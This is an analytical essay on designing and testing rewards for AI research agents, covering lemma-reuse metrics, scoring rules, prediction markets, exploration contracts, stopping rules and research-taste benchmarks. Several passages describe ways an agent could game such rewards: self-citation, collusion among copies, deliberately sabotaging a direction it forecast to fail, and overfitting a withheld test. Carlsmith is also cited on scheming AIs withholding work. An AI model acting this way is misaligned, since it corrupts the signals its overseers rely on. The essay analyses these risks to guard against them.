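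The agent can also create the uses itself. Suppose it writes the 30-line lemma and then ten theorems that each cite it. It has saved 80 lines by the formula, even though nobody wanted the ten theorems. Productivity, one of the standard measures that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, has the same weakness. It scores a concept by how much of the agent's own later work builds on it, so an agent rewarded for productivity could raise the score just by continuing to build on the concept.

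Excluding an agent's citations of its own work wouldn't be enough if the other agents were copies of the same model. They would all learn from the same reward, and could increase it just as well by citing one another. A safer method is to choose the target problems in advance, give the lemma to an independent prover, and reward only the improvement in the prover's results. The experiment in which Ota and colleagues gave their lemmas to GPT models is a small version of this. The problems came from a textbook, so the agent couldn't gain by inventing problems that suited its lemmas.

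This would take a lot of compute, since testing 38 lemmas separately on 30 problems takes 1,140 attempts, and measuring a small improvement would require more than one attempt at each problem. It also leaves a credit-assignment problem. If two lemmas do the same job, removing either one makes no difference, so a test that removes them one at a time would value both at zero. If the laboratory adds them one at a time instead, the first one added gets all the credit.

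### Waiting for the third use

Suppose the 30-line lemma gets one use every four months. At the end of a six-month project, it has been used once and its net saving is −19 lines. The net saving doesn't become positive until the end of the first year. A laboratory that settles the reward at six months would discourage the agent from writing the lemma, but waiting longer brings the usual problems of a late reward.

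The laboratory could train a model to forecast the uses, but Gangloff's results suggest that this would be hard. In 4,244 mathematics papers, the available features and a language model's rating together scored only 0.601 at ranking a paper's later-cited results above its uncited ones. Knowing the kind of result and whether the authors had stated it in their introduction gave 0.625. Forecasts for definitions may be even less accurate, because their form didn't predict their use.

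An agent could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use, as Gangloff suggests. This prevents the agent from discarding a good definition too early, but it still has to decide how much of its resources to devote to developing the definition in the meantime.

### From proofs to experiments

Bengio and Whitammer compare a good body of theorems to a good scientific theory, which predicts the results of many experiments without anyone having to run them. In science, however, a short theory can be false, so any measure of compression has to include the theory's errors. The total length is

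length of the theory + length of the data's description, given the theory

A theory that predicts badly needs a long list of corrections, which makes the second term larger. If two theories fit the data equally well but one is n bits shorter, standard Bayesian reasoning favours the shorter one by a factor of 2ⁿ, or about 1,000 for ten bits.

The answer also depends on how scientists write the theories down. Counting circles would have favoured Ptolemy over Copernicus, while counting the orbit sizes an astronomer had to set independently would have favoured Copernicus. Lean avoids some of this ambiguity because everyone writes in the same formal language.

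Uses are also harder to trace outside a formal library. Gangloff found that even within mathematics, the measures are weaker when dependencies are not explicit. When the task was to identify which results in ordinary papers the authors had put in their introductions, features of a theorem's statement scored only 0.529, barely better than guessing. Features of the proof scored 0.626, and a language model scored 0.669. In machine learning, software and datasets leave a record when other programs load them, but a researcher can take an idea from a paper without leaving a trace in the code.

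For the detector project, the laboratory could trace which earlier work went into the detector that passed the final test, and reward only that work. Unlike ordinary outcome reward, this would give no credit to a theory that the agent never used. Theorems that cite only one another would earn nothing, however many there were. But most projects fail, and failed projects would still provide no signal.

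Tracing uses would also miss the value of informative failures. An experiment that ruled out the network's last layer could save every later agent a week of work, but it would get no credit, because the final detector wouldn't contain any of its code.

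## Can bets and payment terms reveal which ideas are promising?

An experiment that rules out a network's last layer should change estimates of which directions will work, and a laboratory could reward that change. It would ask forecasters, who could be people or models, how likely each direction is to reach the goal, and pay them according to how accurate their forecasts turn out to be. Economists and statisticians know how to set such payments so that lying doesn't help. Economists have also studied how the timing of researchers' pay affects their willingness to try something new.

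### Paying for honest probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. The rule is *proper* if forecasters can never expect to earn more by reporting a probability they don't believe. One of the oldest is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. It charges a penalty of

(p − y)²

where p is the forecast chance of success, and y is 1 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails.

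Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p. The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster's report, p, affects only (p − q)², which is smallest when p = q, so the forecaster does best by reporting their actual belief, q. The penalty needs to be squared because, if it were just the distance between p and the outcome y, a forecaster who believed the chance was 10% would expect to lose 0.18 by reporting 10% and only 0.10 by reporting zero.

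The remaining term, q(1 − q), is the penalty that even an honest forecaster should expect. It is 0.09 for direction A, which succeeds 10% of the time, and 0.0099 for direction B, which succeeds 1% of the time. If the laboratory pays 1 minus the penalty, an honest forecaster expects about 0.91 on A and 0.99 on B. An agent that earned this payment and chose its own direction would choose B over A, because B's failure is easier to predict, and would expect even more from a project that couldn't succeed.

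The laboratory could pay only for improvement on an earlier forecast. The payment is then the earlier forecast's penalty minus the new one's, and an honest forecaster expects to earn

(q − earlier forecast)²

If the earlier forecast was 1% for both directions, this is 0.09² = 0.0081 for A and 0 for B. That order looks right, but the table shows that it depends on what people believed beforehand.

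| Expected payment | A (10% chance) | B (1% chance) | Certain failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| For improving on a forecast of 1% | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| For improving on a forecast of 10% | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.01 |
| For success | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

When everyone starts at 10%, the forecaster earns nothing for confirming that A is as good as people thought and 0.0081 for showing that B is worse. These amounts make sense as payments for information, since the laboratory learns nothing new about A and saves six months on B, but they would be a mistake as rewards for choosing a direction. An agent that both forecasts and does the research could even profit from sabotage. If the current forecast for A is 10%, the agent can forecast zero, make sure A fails, and collect 0.01 every time.

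The laboratory can avoid this by paying one agent for forecasts and rewarding another for results. It would still need many finished projects to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. A forecaster who correctly raises A from 1% to 10% loses 0.0099 whenever A fails and gains 0.1701 when it succeeds. After ten projects, there is a 35% chance that the better forecaster has lost every time because A has never succeeded.

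### Markets in research claims

In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so the share price is the group's forecast. Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, proposed such markets for disputed scientific claims. He complained that universities mainly reward academics for telling a good story rather than for being right, which for him included being on the right track.

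One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died in 1930, three decades before geologists began to take it seriously. In a market, Wegener could have offered a small bet at odds of 1 to 4, claiming at least a 20% chance of being right. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or risk their own money to lower it. Geologists might not have judged the bet for a century, but Wegener or his children could have sold it at a profit once the evidence improved.

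Hanson also imagines a laboratory that measures the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle. A foundation has put millions of dollars into a market on whether the mass is above a certain threshold, and traders give this a 4% chance. The laboratory spends about $300,000 on an experiment and finds that the chance is at most 0.1%. It secretly bets against a high mass, which moves the price to 2.5%, and then publishes its result. When the price reaches 0.7%, it begins to sell its bets, and makes $400,000. The foundation has paid for an answer without choosing a researcher or a method. At those prices, however, the laboratory gains only about 2.5 cents on each $1 bet, so it would need to hold roughly 16 million of them. A market needs a lot of money in it before a laboratory can fund an experiment by trading on a small change in a small probability.

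The laboratory also has to persuade other traders that its experiment was sound. If it can't, it must take a loss or hold its bets until the final judgement. Selling early therefore brings back the problem of judged rewards. A trader who expects reviewers to admire the theory of sincerity could buy shares in B before the first report and sell them afterwards, without believing that B will work. Traders who expect to hold their shares until the final test have a reason to trade against the higher price, but only if they can recognise the report's flaws.

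A *market scoring rule*, which Hanson proposed in 2003, lets forecasters bet without finding someone to take the other side. They take turns changing a shared forecast, and the sponsor pays each of them for improving on the previous forecast. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who changes the forecast from q to q′ earns ln(q′/q) if the project succeeds and ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q)) if it fails. Suppose one forecaster raises the forecast for project A from 1% to 4%, and a second raises it to 10%. If A succeeds, the first earns 1.39 and the second earns 0.92. If A fails, they lose 0.03 and 0.06 respectively. The intermediate forecasts cancel out when the payments are added, so the sponsor's total payment for a given outcome depends only on the opening and closing forecasts. Repeating the current forecast earns nothing.

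These rules need an outcome, but a direction the laboratory doesn't fund won't have one. Suppose a forecaster discovers that B has a 1% chance when the current forecast is 10%. Reporting this earns the forecaster 0.0081 on average if B runs, but nothing if the laboratory drops B, so the forecaster has a reason to wait until the laboratory has committed to B before reporting it. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, note that markets of this kind require some randomness, so that every option has a chance of being selected. The laboratory might fund rejected directions 5% of the time and multiply the forecasters' payments by 20 when it does. Their expected payment would then be the same as if the direction always ran, but the laboratory would have to pay for some projects it expects to fail.

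Even then, a forecast of what happens if the laboratory funds B may not show the effect of funding B. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that forecasts of deaths under a health measure could be high only because governments adopt the measure when many people are already dying. Similarly, if the laboratory gives B only to its best agents, the forecast for B may be high because of the agents' ability rather than the promise of B.

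### Settling a market without the outcome

Some questions about research never get an outcome at all, such as whether the detector would work on a future model that has learned to hide what it represents as false. Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market that can pay forecasters anyway. Each forecaster sees all the earlier forecasts, combines them with private evidence and reports a new probability. After each report the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast, r, then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who changed the probability from q to q′ earns

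r × ln(q′/q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q′)/(1 − q))

If a forecaster raises A from 1% to 10% and the market closes at 8%, the forecaster earns about 0.10. If the market closes back at 1%, the forecaster loses about 0.07.

The final forecaster knows everything that earlier forecasters revealed, and more, so an honest forecaster's best guess at the final forecast is their own current probability. But agreeing on a confident forecast pays more than agreeing on an uncertain one, so a forecaster could exaggerate to push later forecasters towards certainty. Enough independent evidence from later forecasters would outweigh the exaggeration, so the market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and uses the formula only for earlier ones. The market needs more of these flat-fee forecasters when each has weaker evidence, which is a drawback in early research, where nobody knows much.

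Srinivasan and colleagues prove that if everyone else reports honestly, a forecaster expects to lose by lying. The proof assumes that forecasters are rational, don't mind risk and have the same prior beliefs, and that each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' once the true answer is fixed. Dishonest arrangements can also be stable. For example, forecasters could all repeat the same number whatever they know, although this would earn them nothing, or all swap the meanings of yes and no.

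Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for the detector project. Suppose all the forecasters share the reviewer's taste for polished theory, and the market on B closes at 30% although the true chance is 1%. The forecaster who raised the price from 1% to 30% earns 0.78. If the real outcome settled the market, that forecaster would lose 0.31 on average. A laboratory that filled the market with copies of one model would run a high risk of this failure, because the copies have the same training and probably make many of the same mistakes.

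There is little experimental evidence either way. Srinivasan and colleagues didn't test their market, and they report that experiments with related methods had mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2019 market on whether published findings would replicate. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to be right about 75% of the findings. But the traders had expected the replications to decide their payments, so this result is not good evidence for markets that settle themselves. The paper argues that if traders in an ordinary market knew that only the final price would count, they would be trading in a bubble. The random ending and payment formula in Srinivasan and colleagues' design answer part of this objection, but the design is still connected to the truth only through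 what forecasters know.

### Betting on theorems

Mathematics has a more reliable way to settle bets, because a proof can decide a question that nobody could answer when the betting began. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much in setting the odds. It requires anyone certain of the axioms to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, so it can't represent the view of a mathematician who is 80% confident in an unproved theorem.

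*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces that requirement with a market. Every statement in a formal language has a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on a given day is the probability the reasoner assigns to the statement that day. A slow process publishes theorems, much as mathematicians add checked proofs to a library. The traders are computer programs that buy and sell shares based on past prices. A trader that buys a share in a conjecture for 10 cents makes 90 cents if a proof appears later.

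A sequence of prices is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. If conjectures of a certain form kept turning out true while their prices stayed at 10 cents, a simple program could make unlimited profits by buying them. A logical inductor's prices must therefore eventually reflect the pattern, often long before the proofs arrive. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, describes the reasoner's goal as anticipating which statements a rote proof search will settle.

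Traders can exploit some mispricing even while a statement is undecided. If a conjecture costs 50 cents and its negation costs 40 cents, a trader who buys both is sure to make 10 cents, because exactly one of them is true and will pay a dollar. If a question has no pattern that an efficient program could find, prices settle on the right frequency, such as about 10% for the claim that some very distant digit of π is 7.

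Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that provably produces such prices. But its guarantees apply in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, so the price of any one conjecture next month could be badly wrong. They call the algorithm impractical and add that it doesn't decide what to think about. The traders are mathematical constructs, not agents being trained, so the theorem doesn't show that rewarding a research agent for such bets would improve its research.

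A bet on whether a statement is true would also fail to reward usefulness. In the twin-prime project, the price of a bet on the lemma that the middle number is a multiple of 6 would rise to $1 within a week, whether or not the lemma helps. A trader could instead bet that having the lemma shortens the shortest proof of the twin-prime conjecture by at least 1,000 symbols. That is also a formal statement, but settling the bet would require finding the shortest proof both with and without the lemma, which is far beyond any computer if the proofs are long. For direction A, there is no formal statement to bet on, because the project's success depends on how real networks behave.

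### Paying for exploration

Better forecasts would help the laboratory decide what to fund, but researchers also respond to how and when they are paid. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models this with an employer and a worker over two periods. In each period the worker can use a familiar method with a known chance of success, try a new method whose chance is unknown, or shirk. The employer sees only whether the worker succeeded.

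Let f be the familiar method's chance of success, m the new method's expected chance at the start, and m′ its expected chance after one success. Manso assumes that m is below f and m′ is above it. A worker who explores tries the new method first, keeps it after a success and goes back to the familiar method after a failure. Leaving wages and effort aside, exploring produces at least as many expected successes as staying with the familiar method if

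m ≥ f / (1 + m′ − f)

Suppose the familiar method works 50% of the time. The new one has a 40% chance of being good. If it is good, it works 90% of the time, and otherwise it works 10% of the time. Then m is 0.42 and m′ is about 0.79. The right-hand side is about 0.39, which is less than m, so the worker should explore. Exploring produces an average of 1.04 successes over the two periods, compared with 1 for using the familiar method twice. The new method does worse on average in the first period, but trying it gives the worker information to use in the second. With more periods, the same information would be worth more.

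An ordinary bonus for early success discourages exploration, because a worker is more likely to earn it by using the familiar method. In the cheapest contract that gets the worker to explore, the employer pays nothing for a success in the first period unless another success follows, but does pay for a success that follows a failure. So a worker who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

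Sometimes the employer should even pay for an early failure. This can be the cheapest option when an early failure is stronger evidence that the worker explored than two successes are. In the example, exploring raises the chance of an early failure from 50% to 58% (1.16 times) and the chance of two successes from 25% to 33% (1.32 times), so the employer should reward the two successes. For a bolder idea, an early failure could be the stronger evidence. The employer must then also offer enough for later success, because otherwise a worker could collect the payment for failure by doing nothing.

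The threat of dismissal discourages shirking, but it also makes the familiar method more attractive to a worker who wants to avoid an early failure. Manso also shows that an employer who can't commit to both periods in advance, and so offers only one period at a time, must pay more for exploration and sometimes can't get it at any price. These results show the cheapest way to pay for exploration once the employer wants it, but they don't imply that exploring is always worthwhile.

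### Two ways of funding biologists

Manso cites a laboratory experiment in which pay that tolerated early failure and rewarded later success encouraged innovation. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for this effect in the careers of academic life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its investigators change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came with shorter review cycles and results specified in advance, and scientists who failed had trouble renewing them.

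Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won early-career prizes, giving more weight to those whose records most resembled the HHMI group's. They looked at how each group's output changed after the date of the HHMI appointments, and estimated that an appointment raised a scientist's number of papers by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. HHMI investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment, after adjusting for the papers' age.

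One would expect both hits and flops to increase if the investigators were taking more risks. If HHMI had simply picked scientists who were about to do better, there would be no obvious reason for the flops to increase. But HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The appointments also brought generous funding and freedom from detailed plans, so we can't tell from the study how much of the effect came from tolerance of failure. The study measured success by citations, which are a poor guide to whether a research direction reaches a particular goal.

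### A researcher without a wage

A trained AI doesn't earn a wage, look for promotion or worry about losing its job. This is close to a case in Manso's model where neither method requires any effort from the worker. The worker and the employer then want the same thing, so no special contract is necessary. By this reasoning, a reward for the project's final result is enough. Such a reward already doesn't penalize early failure, although the AI would need a great many projects to learn from it.

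The advice against rewarding early success applies to models as well. Suppose the two-period worker is a model that gets a reward of 1 for each success, so it averages 1.04 over both periods by exploring and 1 by using the familiar method. If first-period success also earns a bonus, the model has a 42% chance of getting it by exploring and a 50% chance by using the familiar method. Any bonus above 0.5 therefore makes the familiar method the better choice, even for a model with no aversion to failure, and training will move the model towards it.

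Rewarding early failure makes much less sense, because it would mostly teach an AI agent to run experiments that fail. The employer in Manso's model does it only because he cannot see which method the worker chooses, whereas a laboratory can record everything its agent does. A laboratory that wants its agent to try new methods can check directly whether it did, though it may still struggle to tell a promising new method from a pointless one.

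Bets are often designed on the assumption that the bettor is indifferent to risk. Many people dislike risk, which can distort the probabilities they report. Models trained with a basic policy gradient should fit the assumption quite well, because that training increases the average reward, though algorithms such as GRPO that rescale rewards within each group could weaken the fit. Copies of a model are also less likely than people to have independent evidence, so a market that settles on its own final forecast seems to suit models less well than one that waits for results.

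### When to stop

The laboratory also has to decide when to give up on a direction. Suppose it thinks that there is a 20% chance that direction A is sound. If A is sound, each month of work has an 11% chance of producing a detector that passes the final test. If not, A will never produce one. Over six months, this gives a success rate of 0.2 × (1 − 0.89⁶), or about 10%, as in the original example. After n months without success, the chance that A is sound has fallen to

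s = 0.2 × 0.89ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.89ⁿ + 0.8)

If success is worth V and a month of work costs c, the laboratory should pay for another month as long as

s × 0.11 × V ≥ c

Each unsuccessful month lowers s, so if the next month of work isn't worthwhile, no later month will be either, and the laboratory can stop. If success is worth 60 months of work, the next month is worthwhile only if it has at least a 1.67% chance of success.

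| Months without success | Chance that A is sound (%) | Chance of success next month (%) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 2.20 | Continue |
| 1 | 18.2 | 2.00 | Continue |
| 2 | 16.5 | 1.82 | Continue |
| 3 | 15.0 | 1.65 | Stop |

Under this rule, the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost by 0.60 months of work, compared with 0.32 if the laboratory always continues for up to six months. If success were worth 100 months of work, the laboratory should fund all six months. Direction B, with a 2% chance of being sound and the same monthly rate, would have a 0.22% chance of success in the first month and wouldn't be worth funding for even that month in either case.

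The rule depends strongly on when success is possible. Suppose a sound version of A needs three months of preparation before it can succeed, with the same 10% chance overall. Three months without a detector are then no evidence against A, and the fourth month has about a 4% chance of success. A laboratory that used the table would stop just before the work could succeed. It should ask forecasters when they expect the first success as well as how likely it is, and score both answers against finished projects.

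Stopping early also changes what the agent learns. If the laboratory stops every project that hasn't succeeded within three months, the agent never earns a reward for a direction that takes four, and training will steer it towards quicker ones. The laboratory could let a randomly chosen tenth of the projects due to stop run for the full six months, and multiply the reward for any success after the third month by ten. On average, the agent would then get the same reward as if every project had run to the end, although the rare large rewards would make training noisier. With the figures in the table, the average project would take about 3.2 months instead of 5.7, and the laboratory would learn from the extra runs how often it was stopping too soon.

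## How can a reward scheme be tested when its target cannot be checked?

Suppose the laboratory trains one agent on final results, another on early reviews and a third on a critic's forecasts, and every agent's reward goes up. The laboratory can't tell from these rewards which agent became the best researcher, because each agent learned to raise a different one. To compare the agents, it needs a test that it didn't use to train any of them.

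Testing a reward scheme can involve far more work per evaluation than training can, because it requires fewer evaluations. Training needs a score for every attempt, which could mean perhaps tens of thousands of scores, while a comparison of three agents might need a few hundred. An evaluation that takes an expert a week is too slow to use as a reward but may be practical for a test.

### What different tests can show

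A withheld gold evaluation can show whether an agent learned to do the task or only to raise the proxy score. For example, MIRA's chemistry formula fitted the visible data almost perfectly but scored 0 on the withheld data. But this test requires an existing, trustworthy way to score the final result, and it loses its value if the agent sees the score too often. Suppose luck in training gives a detector's score a standard deviation of 2 points. An agent that trains 100 equally good versions and submits the highest-scoring one will gain about 5 points (2.5 × 2) without improving the detector.

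The laboratory can also ask a model to forecast results published after its training ends, so it can't just remember them. This is a good test of the judge or critic inside a reward scheme. But the test leaves out theories that never produce a method, because published results rarely include them.

Experts can compare agents on questions the experts have answered but not yet published. They know which approaches failed, and the agents can't look up the answers. But expert judgement is fallible, and the AI safety researchers in the TASTE benchmark agreed with one another only about half the time.

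### Planting dead ends

None of these tests directly measures whether an agent can recognise a hopeless direction. The laboratory could test this by planting hopeless directions in the project. In the detector project, it could shuffle the true and false labels in one dataset, so that no detector could learn anything real from it. To test whether the agent recognises unproductive abstraction, it could also supply the beginnings of a theory whose definitions fit every possible network. The theorems would then hold equally for honest and dishonest models, so further work on them would never produce a detector.

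The test would also need directions that work but look bad at first, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by giving up on everything. A simple score is

share of dead ends dropped + share of good directions kept − 1

An agent that drops everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and one that never drops anything also scores 0. An agent that decides at random scores 0 on average, and one with perfect judgement scores 1.

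The nearest test seems to be SOOHAK, a collection of math problems written by 64 mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution*, 99 of the problems contain a contradiction or lack a necessary assumption, and a model gets credit on these only for identifying the flaw. The best model, GLM-5, identified it just under half the time, and the Qwen3 models less than 3% of the time. Larger models with more time to reason solved more of the sound problems but didn't improve in the same way at spotting the flawed ones.

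Developers have since released much stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date. The task is also easier in one respect than recognising a dead end in research, because a careful reader can find the flaw in the problem itself. An agent can notice shuffled labels only after several detectors have failed, and it then has to decide whether the data or its own work is at fault.

Planted dead ends only cover mistakes the laboratory has thought of. If the laboratory also trained the agent on them, the agent might learn to recognise planted dead ends instead of learning when to stop.

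### Measuring taste by the computing it saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests one part of research taste by results instead of opinions. It gives a model a problem and measures how well the model designs experiments and learns from them. The test has eight tasks from AI development, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret. In a sample task that is not part of the test, the researcher must choose 500 million tokens of web text, from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts high-quality text as well as possible.

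To separate taste from programming skill, the model being tested only describes experiments in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries them out and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. After each experiment that produces a solution, the model sees the solution's score on one set of data, but the final result depends on a second set whose scores the model never sees.

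Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and the same budget. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. They then compared how quickly the model and the expert reached the same score, using the lower of their two final scores:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach the score / model's hours to reach it

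If the model needs 20 hours to match what the expert achieved in 40, its multiplier is 2. (For models far from the experts' level, Jaffe and Sherburn make the comparison through intermediate models.)

The test covered 20 models, with six attempts at each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ enormously between them. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the models because it averages a model's attempts but uses only the best expert's. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

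### Why didn't final scores speed up?

The best models' compute multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the quality of each model's final solution, ignoring how long it took, and found a steady doubling time of 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both measures come from the same attempts. They probably diverge because progress slows down during an attempt, so the last improvements take the most computing. Suppose an expert's score rises as follows, with the final score set to 1:

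| Expert's hours | Expert's score | Multiplier of a model that finishes with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.075 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1.0 | 1 |

When a model's final score doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, its multiplier rises by only 50%. If a later model's final score rises by 22%, from 0.9 to 1.1, and it passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier quadruples from 0.5 to 2. As models approach the experts' level, steady improvement in their scores can therefore look like a sudden acceleration in the computing they save.

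The real figures fit this explanation. Between GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold, from 0.28 to 2.30, while the final score rose only from 0.70 to 1.14. The saving in computing is real and would be valuable to a laboratory, but it is weak evidence that models' judgement began to improve faster in December 2025. Final scores may also have begun to rise faster, by an amount too small to detect with so few models. The largest change in their trend fell on the same date, but chance would produce one that large about 12% of the time.

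### Taking the score away

TasteVal gives the researcher a reliable number to improve, which early research usually lacks, so a model could do well by making many sensible adjustments to known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, Claude Fable 5.0, classify 540 of the final solutions and about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts. It found none with a major component that was new to the literature. Of the human experts' solutions, 72% combined existing methods and another 20% followed a standard recipe. None of them had a new major component either, so the tasks may not require one.

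Jaffe and Sherburn also rewrote four of the tasks so that the model never saw a score. It knew someone would score its solution, but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The comparison with experts is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores.

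Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its own training data, but scores on that data often predicted the hidden test score poorly. Choosing a good proxy is part of research taste, and this design lets a laboratory measure how well an agent does it, because the laboratory has the hidden test and the agent does not.

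In a further test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 of the experiments before seeing the results. Guessing that each experiment would match the previous score gave an average error of 0.61 on the scoring scale. Random variation in training and scoring makes an error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models closed half the gap between those two errors. These forecasts usefully supplement forecasts of published results because they cover weak ideas that would never have reached a journal. But they still leave out ideas that never led to a working solution, because Jaffe and Sherburn kept only experiments with a score.

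The records also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, a weakness the multiplier does not reflect. The best human experts began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its score varied, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Misreading one noisy result does little harm when another experiment takes an hour, but in a longer project it could end work on a promising direction.

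### Shadowing an unpublished paper

Peter Kirgis, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues found this kind of mistake in a test on open questions, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). In what they call a *shadow evaluation*, an agent gets the central question of a good paper that is finished but unpublished, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer.

In shadow evaluations based on two papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions, and the original authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second model in a different set-up failed in similar ways.

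The reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, according to the team's own summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents tried these directions on poor or synthetic data, got discouraging results and dropped them. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards, although they finished with time to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

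A calculation with invented numbers shows why this was a mistake. Suppose a direction has a 20% chance of being sound. A quick trial on poor data fails 80% of the time if the direction is sound and 95% of the time if it isn't. After a failure, the chance that the direction is sound is

0.2 × 0.80 / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

So the failure is almost no reason to stop. With better data, a sound direction might fail only 20% of the time, and a failure would lower the chance that the direction is sound to 5%. The agents had the money to run better trials, but they treated the weak evidence as strong.

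The agents also reviewed their own work and found many of the problems that the human experts later raised. They responded by adding caveats rather than changing direction. A reward for good proposals or accurate self-criticism might therefore have scored these agents highly. They failed between the proposal and the final paper, when they had to decide what a disappointing result meant.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, and that they disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck. A reader commented that the test also measures the software around the model, which affects how an agent manages its time and uses reviews. The second set-up makes the software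 a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

Opus 4.8 did much better on TasteVal, where its final solutions were about as good as the best experts' and its multiplier was 0.84. The conditions differed in several ways, so we can't say exactly what caused the gap. The most obvious difference is that TasteVal gives the model a well-defined problem and a score after each experiment, while the agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide for themselves what counted as progress.

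Reports from inside AI companies show a similar unevenness. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Part of the rise may come from researchers delegating different tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas…* (2026). Some OpenAI researchers said the agents still lack research taste. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra credited people with all the central ideas they named. But for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some described developing ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent.

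Newer models also fall short on everyday work. In a November 2026 report listed in *Our latest work*, Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Can checkable research come first?

If agents are best at research with clear feedback, a laboratory could train them on that and hope that the skill carries over. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a careful case for starting there. *Alignment research* is work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, and Carlsmith divides research into three kinds according to how people evaluate it:

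- In "number-go-up" research, the main question is whether a precise measurement improved.
- In normal science, people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data, what new predictions it makes, or whether the mathematics is right.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal proofs settle much, so people mostly have to think about it.

Carlsmith argues that people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a much worse one in conceptual subjects such as philosophy and futurism. Much of alignment research is normal science, so it should be possible to automate that part first. The automated researchers could then do an enormous amount of work on ways to evaluate the conceptual part. For example, they could test methods that help people judge difficult arguments, or study how an AI trained on tasks that people can check behaves on tasks that they can't.

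Carlsmith therefore proposes investigating whether skill at experiments carries over to philosophy, rather than assuming it does, with far more labour than human researchers could supply. Other sciences face the same problem, so companies have strong commercial reasons to solve it. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes may matter less in those sciences and solutions may arrive too late for alignment. The plan also needs protection against scheming AIs, which might sabotage research or withhold their best work.

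### What if the model misses something?

Several commenters on the essay questioned whether the conceptual part could follow so easily. One pointed out that checking an insight is different from checking that nothing is missing. A person can usually confirm a gap that a model finds in a theory, but if the model says the theory looks fine, nobody can confirm that it has overlooked nothing. A laboratory could train a model to produce insights that people can verify and still not know how many important ones it misses.

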